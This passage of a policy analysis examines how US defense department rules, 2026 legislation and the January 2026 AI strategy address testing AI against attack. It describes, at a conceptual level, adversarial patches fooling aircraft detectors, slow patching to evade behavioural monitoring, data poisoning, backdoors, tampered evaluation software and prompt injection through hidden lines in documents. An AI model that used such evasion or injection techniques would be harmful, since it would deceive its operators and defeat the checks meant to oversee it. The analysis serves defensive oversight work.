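| AC-2(12) | Unusual activity on accounts | Could reveal an enemy practicing on the system through an account |
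| AC-4(15) | Forbidden information crossing between security domains | Little, because the system is supposed to receive images |
| SI-10 | Validity of inputs | Helps only if the check can recognize a patch |
| SR-9 | Tampering with components | Little, because the camera itself is untouched |

Input checking comes closest. An ordinary check would confirm only that a file is an image of the right size and format, so a patched image would pass. A better check might look for images with small areas of unusual patterns and send them to an analyst. As with the blurring filter, testers would have to attack the check and the detector together. Kressel and colleagues concede that carefully crafted malicious input "is difficult to prevent".

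The discussion of physical breaches includes a more useful idea: recording how the AI normally behaves and looking for departures from that pattern. Suppose a detector reports about 20 aircraft at an airfield every day for months, then suddenly reports three. The aircraft may have left, or someone may have covered them with patches, and either is worth an analyst's time. An enemy could get around this by adding patches to one or two aircraft a week, but the deception would at least take longer.

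### What an assessor would ask to see

SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions for assessors, with template answers. One question is how the model's "robustness" is "evaluated against adversarial attacks". It is relevant to evasion, but it appears under SI-3, a control on malicious code, which isn't one of the three controls listed for evasion. An assessor who looked up evasion and followed only those three controls would miss it.

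The template answer is that the team regularly evaluates its models "by [methods]", and the team fills in the methods. Program A could complete the answer by naming a standard attack library. A good assessor would ask for the test report, then find out which version the team attacked, what the attackers knew and how far accuracy fell. The template doesn't prompt those questions, but the assessor can at least ask them in an interview, whereas a "yes" can be enough to complete SHIELD's item 5.1.

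Another question, under SI-7, is about using "adversarial training" to test the model. Adversarial training is a defense, not a test, so a team could describe its training in detail and still have no results from an attack on the finished model.

The template answer on poisoned data, under SI-4, is better. It tells the team to build a test set with human-verified answers, compare the model's results with them, and judge how serious any differences are. The team should then trace the source and extent of the poisoning and alert the security office. An assessor could ask to see the test set, the comparison and the alert. The comparison would expose crude poisoning that made the detector worse overall, but it could miss a backdoor.

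Whether penetration testing covers the model is open to interpretation. Kressel and colleagues assign it to the environment and the platform, while the department's guide also assigns it to the model. Their suggested questions are about how often tests happen and what they cover, so a program could truthfully answer "every year, all servers" without having tested the model. Kressel and colleagues also note that NIST includes penetration testing only in its baseline for high-impact systems, although the department's own baselines may differ.

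### The replacement announced in 2025

On September 24, ten weeks after the second version of the guide came out, the department introduced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the process the guide describes (Department of War, 2025). The department criticized the old framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The department aims to replace occasional reviews with automated monitoring and a "constant ATO posture", in which a system would keep its approval through continuous evidence of its security.

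The first CSRMC release consisted of only a two-page outline and a graphic, and the government shutdown delayed the implementation plan, according to *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, from the military communications association AFCEA. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert doubted that the department could stop relying on checklists, since each control needs a test and a record of the result. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, asked whether the change was only cosmetic. She also pointed out that "you could have an ATO system that is not secure". Her point also applies to a well-protected detector that an adversarial patch can fool.

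By 2026, the change still depended partly on persuading people. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. The guide's references to the instruction behind the old framework may be out of date, but it is unconfirmed whether a new instruction has replaced it.

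The new construct could help protect models from attack. It calls for stress testing before a system becomes fully operational, and one of its ten principles is "threat-informed testing". Both could include adversarial patches, but the announcement doesn't mention AI models. Continuous monitoring would help less if it covered only the network, because a patched image looks like ordinary traffic. It would also need to track the detector's reports, in line with MITRE's idea of a behavioral baseline.

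Outside checks on suppliers have meanwhile weakened. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported that the department would keep cybersecurity self-assessments for contractors but would not require the third-party certification it had planned. This affects AI because a company may train a detector on its own network, where an intruder could poison the data before the government receives the model.

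Reciprocity, another principle of the new construct, encourages organizations to accept each other's security assessments. This saves time and money, and the 2025 guide already recommends it for AI, provided that reviewers check whether the evidence fits the new use. That check is essential for attacks on models. If a second air base accepted Program A's package without examining how the engineer had tested the filter, it would get the same vulnerable detector and a falsely reassuring score of 90%.

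## The 2026 defense authorization act and the January 2026 AI strategy

Almost all the rules on attack so far come from the department, which can rewrite or waive them. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress added some on AI security that the department can't waive. Three of its sections could affect whether programs test their AI against attack:

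| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 | Section 1533 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | Security framework and contract rules for AI suppliers | Standard method for assessing AI models |
| Attacks it names | Prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, tampering, supply chain attacks and others | Data poisoning, tampering, theft | None |
| Who must act | The secretary of defense | The secretary, then contractors | The secretary and a team led by CDAO |
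| Due by December 2026 | Policy (June 16), report to Congress (August 31) | Status update (June 16) | Team in place (June 1) |
| Due later | Nothing | Framework and contract rules, with no date | Method (June 1, 2027), assessments (January 1, 2028) |

### A policy on AI cybersecurity

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary 180 days to "develop and implement" a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI. The policy must address seven named threats. One is the model serialization attack, in which someone hides malicious code in a trained model's file so that the code runs when a user loads the file. The list follows the word "including", so the department can add other threats.

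The policy would help the aircraft detector only if it also covered evasion, which the list doesn't mention. The list also omits data poisoning, although poisoned data from a supplier would count as a supply chain attack. A summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) puts data poisoning under section 1512, but the term appears only in section 1513.

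The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A backdoor is clearly corruption, but it's arguable whether a printed patch counts as either, because an enemy who sticks one on its own bomber hasn't tampered with the detector.

The duty applies to the secretary, so a program has nothing to comply with until the policy exists. Congress also left the department to decide who runs the tests, how skilled the attackers must be and what score is good enough. Even so, the duty is firmer than the Pathway's line 2.1.7, which called only for guidance.

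It is unconfirmed whether the department issued the policy or sent Congress the August report, which was to identify gaps in the department's defenses against AI-specific threats. The 2025 tailoring guide predates the act by five months, though the department could reissue it with firmer wording.

Sections 1512 and 1515 both cover training, and the Pentagon has made some progress on it. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported on a senior official's plans that November. Better training could help authorizing officials who don't know that a patch test exists, provided it covers attacks on AI as well as the use of AI.

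### Contract rules for suppliers

Section 1513 is the one that could eventually bind companies. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to develop a framework of security practices, then amend the defense purchasing regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department, whatever its size.

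The framework must cover data poisoning, "adversarial tampering" and theft. It protects training data, model parameters and the software used to evaluate a model. Protecting the evaluation software is sensible, because an intruder who altered it could make a weak detector appear to pass its tests. But most of the framework concerns keeping intruders away from the vendor's files, and a vendor could follow all of it without ever testing the finished detector against an adversarial patch.

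The framework must also prioritize the most capable AI systems, those that hackers would most want to steal. A small company's aircraft detector might receive little attention, even though an enemy air force would be very interested in it.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, puts the framework's deadline at 180 days, but the statute applies that deadline only to a status update for Congress. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, which gives the department a lawful reason to keep the rules light.

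Contract rules on poisoned data may have to wait until the department settles how to reform the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. Congress wants the framework to extend existing programs such as CMMC where feasible, but the department halted the scheme's next phase in 2026. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggested that one likely reason was that businesses had difficulty meeting the existing standards. In September the department was still going through contractors' comments on the reform, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

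### An assessment from outside the program

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) may do the most for independent checking, although it doesn't mention attack. It requires the secretary to set up a team, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The secretary must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028.

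The secretary's staff would do the assessing, so a program's own claims wouldn't be enough. The assessment could include attack tests under security or under the "reliable" principle. But the team could instead write a method that measures accuracy on ordinary images and checks the server's paperwork. Congress also attached no consequence to a bad result, so a system could fail its assessment and stay in use.

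The definition of "major" excludes many systems. A system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military operations or other department functions, and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot for the whole workforce would probably qualify, but a detector used by 60 analysts probably wouldn't. Congress didn't define "user," though, so the detector might qualify if the department also counted the commanders who read its reports.

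Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that the timetable is slow when companies release new models many times a year. Both objections are stronger when the concern is attack, because an enemy will choose a target for its military value rather than its number of users.

The team was due on June 1, 2026, with a briefing to Congress within 30 days of its creation. The department didn't have to announce the team or the briefing, and whether it met the June 1 deadline is unconfirmed. Similarly, at the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign of a steering committee on advanced AI that the act required by April 1.

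### Other provisions and pending bills

Two smaller provisions affect security testing in opposite ways. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1507 requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing. This requirement matters more after the 2025 staff cuts at the test office. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted software. Deadlines help when paperwork sits unread for months, but they leave officials less time to request tests that the program didn't run.

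The House bill for the next act, US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is H.R. 8800, introduced on May 13, 2026. By July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the House and Senate versions included reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. That could give the department a record of successful attacks, which it lacks. On autonomous weapons, the House version would give the department a year to update its policy, while the Senate version would write much more of the policy into law. An early House Armed Services Committee text would create a central repository of testing facilities and regional test hubs, which might help a small program find someone to attack its model. These provisions could all change before a final text becomes law.

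A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report material vulnerabilities in their models within seven days and national security incidents within 72 hours, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was accurate. Companies would be vouching for themselves, though a false certification to the Pentagon is riskier than a careless "yes" in SHIELD. The bill wasn't law when Vincent reported on it in October, and most makers of specialized detectors would fall below its threshold.

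### Speed in the January strategy

Three weeks after the act became law, the Department of War (2026) emphasized a different aim, adopting AI quickly. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and launches seven projects to set the pace. He argues that military AI is a race, that commercial models improve very quickly, and that troops can't rely on models that are months or years old. He concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

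CDAO must arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying them. Courtney notes that the services' approval processes routinely take three to six months. The deadline also leaves little time for attack tests. If an outside team starts work at public release and needs six weeks to design and run attacks on a new model, its report will arrive 12 days after the deadline for putting the model into use.

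Updating models quickly can also help defend them. Hegseth wants to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and a detector that its team can retrain in a week is harder to attack than one that stays the same for years. But the team has to notice the attack first, and a detector gives no error message when it misses a well-hidden bomber. Swarm Forge, one of the seven projects, is to test new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Its teams could become skilled at attacking models, and the department could then have them attack its own models.

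The incentives are less encouraging. CDAO is to rank AI projects by speed and impact and report on them monthly. The memorandum requires measures of deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, but none of resistance to attack. A manager would drop in the ranking by pausing for a test like Program B's, but not by copying Program A.

### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts some testing rules among the obstacles, though the instruction could also mean removing obstacles that testers face.

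The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Live fire testing has a basis in statute, but the rule that AI testers must include evasion attacks in their tests comes from the department's test manual, so the board could presumably waive it. The board could presumably also waive the duty in Directive 3000.09 to build weapons that resist attack. The act requires the department to tell Congress when it waives that directive, but the memorandum doesn't require the board to report or publish its other waivers.

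It is less clear whether the board could waive the policy due under section 1512. The board cannot remove the secretary's duty to issue and implement a policy. But the policy will be a department document, and someone could argue that excusing a single program from a patch test leaves the policy in place. Congress could have prevented this argument by putting the duty to test in the statute.

### What "Responsible AI" now means

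The memorandum discusses "Responsible AI" under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity as another primary criterion for buying models. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". Only "securely" relates to attack, and it is as vague as "security" was in the 2020 principles.

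The memorandum understates how much truthfulness and robustness overlap. If a hidden line in a news report makes a chatbot leave an airfield out of its summary, the summary is no longer truthful. A benchmark of ordinary questions would miss this failure. CDAO could catch it by adding hostile documents to the benchmark, which would require no new authority.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the objectivity rule "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". He also asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets (R Street Institute, *Tech leader*). The department has gone ahead, sending acquisition leaders guidance on "truth-seeking" and neutral AI in October (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It can evidently get instructions on AI to its buyers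 within a year when its leaders want to, which makes the long wait for contract language on attack testing harder to excuse.

Basumallik and colleagues see a conflict between the memorandum and section 1513, which requires a real comparison of costs and benefits. Hegseth seems to have decided the outcome of that comparison in advance. Courtney accepts the need for speed but complains that neither the act nor the memorandum makes attack testing part of operational testing, so a system could perform well and still be "adversarially fragile". He proposes a mandatory attack test for every AI program, with the results kept in a standard record that accompanies the model.

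His paper also offers a way to combine testing with speed. Low-risk office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, intelligence aids would get a 15-day review, and weapons would go through the full process. The idea is good, but he puts document summarizers in the fastest group, although a summarizer that reads foreign documents is an obvious target for prompt injection. The groups should depend partly on whether an enemy can supply the input.

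### The president's memorandum

President Trump's June order, which also called for the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, gives more weight to testing than Hegseth's strategy does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires rigorous testing and states that national security agencies "shall assure" that the AI they adopt is designed to be robust. The secretary and the intelligence chief had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for White House review. A strategy with baseline AI security practices was due the same day. Neither document had a publication date, and neither has been confirmed to exist.

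The order defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". Attack might count as one of those circumstances, but the order's definition doesn't mention it, while the Pathway's does. If the new Directive 3000.09 takes its definition from the order, a weapons program could again meet a requirement to be "robust" by testing only in conditions such as fog and glare.

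### Where the Pathway and Toolkit stand

Hegseth's memorandum doesn't cancel or replace the Pathway, and it doesn't mention the Pathway, the Toolkit, or the five ethical principles. It tells CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy but sets no deadline. The presidential order doesn't mention the Pathway either. The Pathway therefore appears to remain in force, and the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still relies on it. But where the memorandum and the Pathway conflict, a secretary's order outranks a deputy secretary's strategy, so a program manager who cited the Pathway to justify a two-month delay would be in a weak position.

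The ethical principles have lasted, even though Hegseth dismissed "equitable AI" in his speech. Congress made compliance with ethical principles part of the assessment method in section 1533. In August 2026, CDAO still described the Toolkit as a way to ensure alignment with the principles.

The Toolkit is available, and CDAO says it will keep updating it. CDAO made some small edits when the name changed between February and August. In February, it offered help with "potential risks and ethical considerations" and called the Toolkit a minimum viable product. By August, CDAO had dropped both phrases, but the Toolkit was still a self-assessment.

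Who does the work is less certain. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* reproduces budget text in which a Responsible AI Division chairs the department's working council and plans several pilots of the Toolkit in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Matthew Johnson was still chief of responsible AI by title in September 2025, but DefenseScoop found budget documents stating that CDAO's chief technology officer's organization "no longer exists". In 2026 CDAO's website had a page for an initiative called *AI Assurance*. The work has probably continued under that name, but it is unconfirmed whether the division still exists or what happened to it when CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November.

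The office's public advice on attack is thin. As of August 2026, CDAO's *Risk Management* page lists six questions for organizations to ask themselves. They cover the main cybersecurity risks, plans for "AI-specific security incidents", monitoring, following guidance, the name of the authorizing official, and audits and stress tests. None mentions adversarial attack, poisoned data or prompt injection. The page doesn't link to DAGR, but it links to the previous administration's national security framework on AI risk, which the president's order appears to have rescinded in June.

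### Stronger for the department, weaker for programs

The act puts a stronger duty on the department than the 2022 Pathway and 2023 Toolkit did. Congress has named several attacks, ordered standards for testing and set dates, and the secretary can't waive these requirements. But as of December 2026, programs themselves are under a weaker duty than before, because the act gives them no test to run until the department issues its rules, and the January strategy has made the existing rules easier to avoid.

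The effect depends on the system. The analysts' detector has never been subject to a firm requirement for a patch test. The drone that finds and attacks aircraft by itself could lose the most protection, because its requirements come from a directive and a manual that the board could waive. The chatbot that summarizes foreign news could gain the most. The test manual doesn't cover it, but section 1512 names prompt injection, and with 500 users the chatbot could count as a major system. Unless the department's own policy requires something sooner, the first deadline for an assessment by someone outside the program is January 1, 2028, and the assessor may not have to attack the chatbot.
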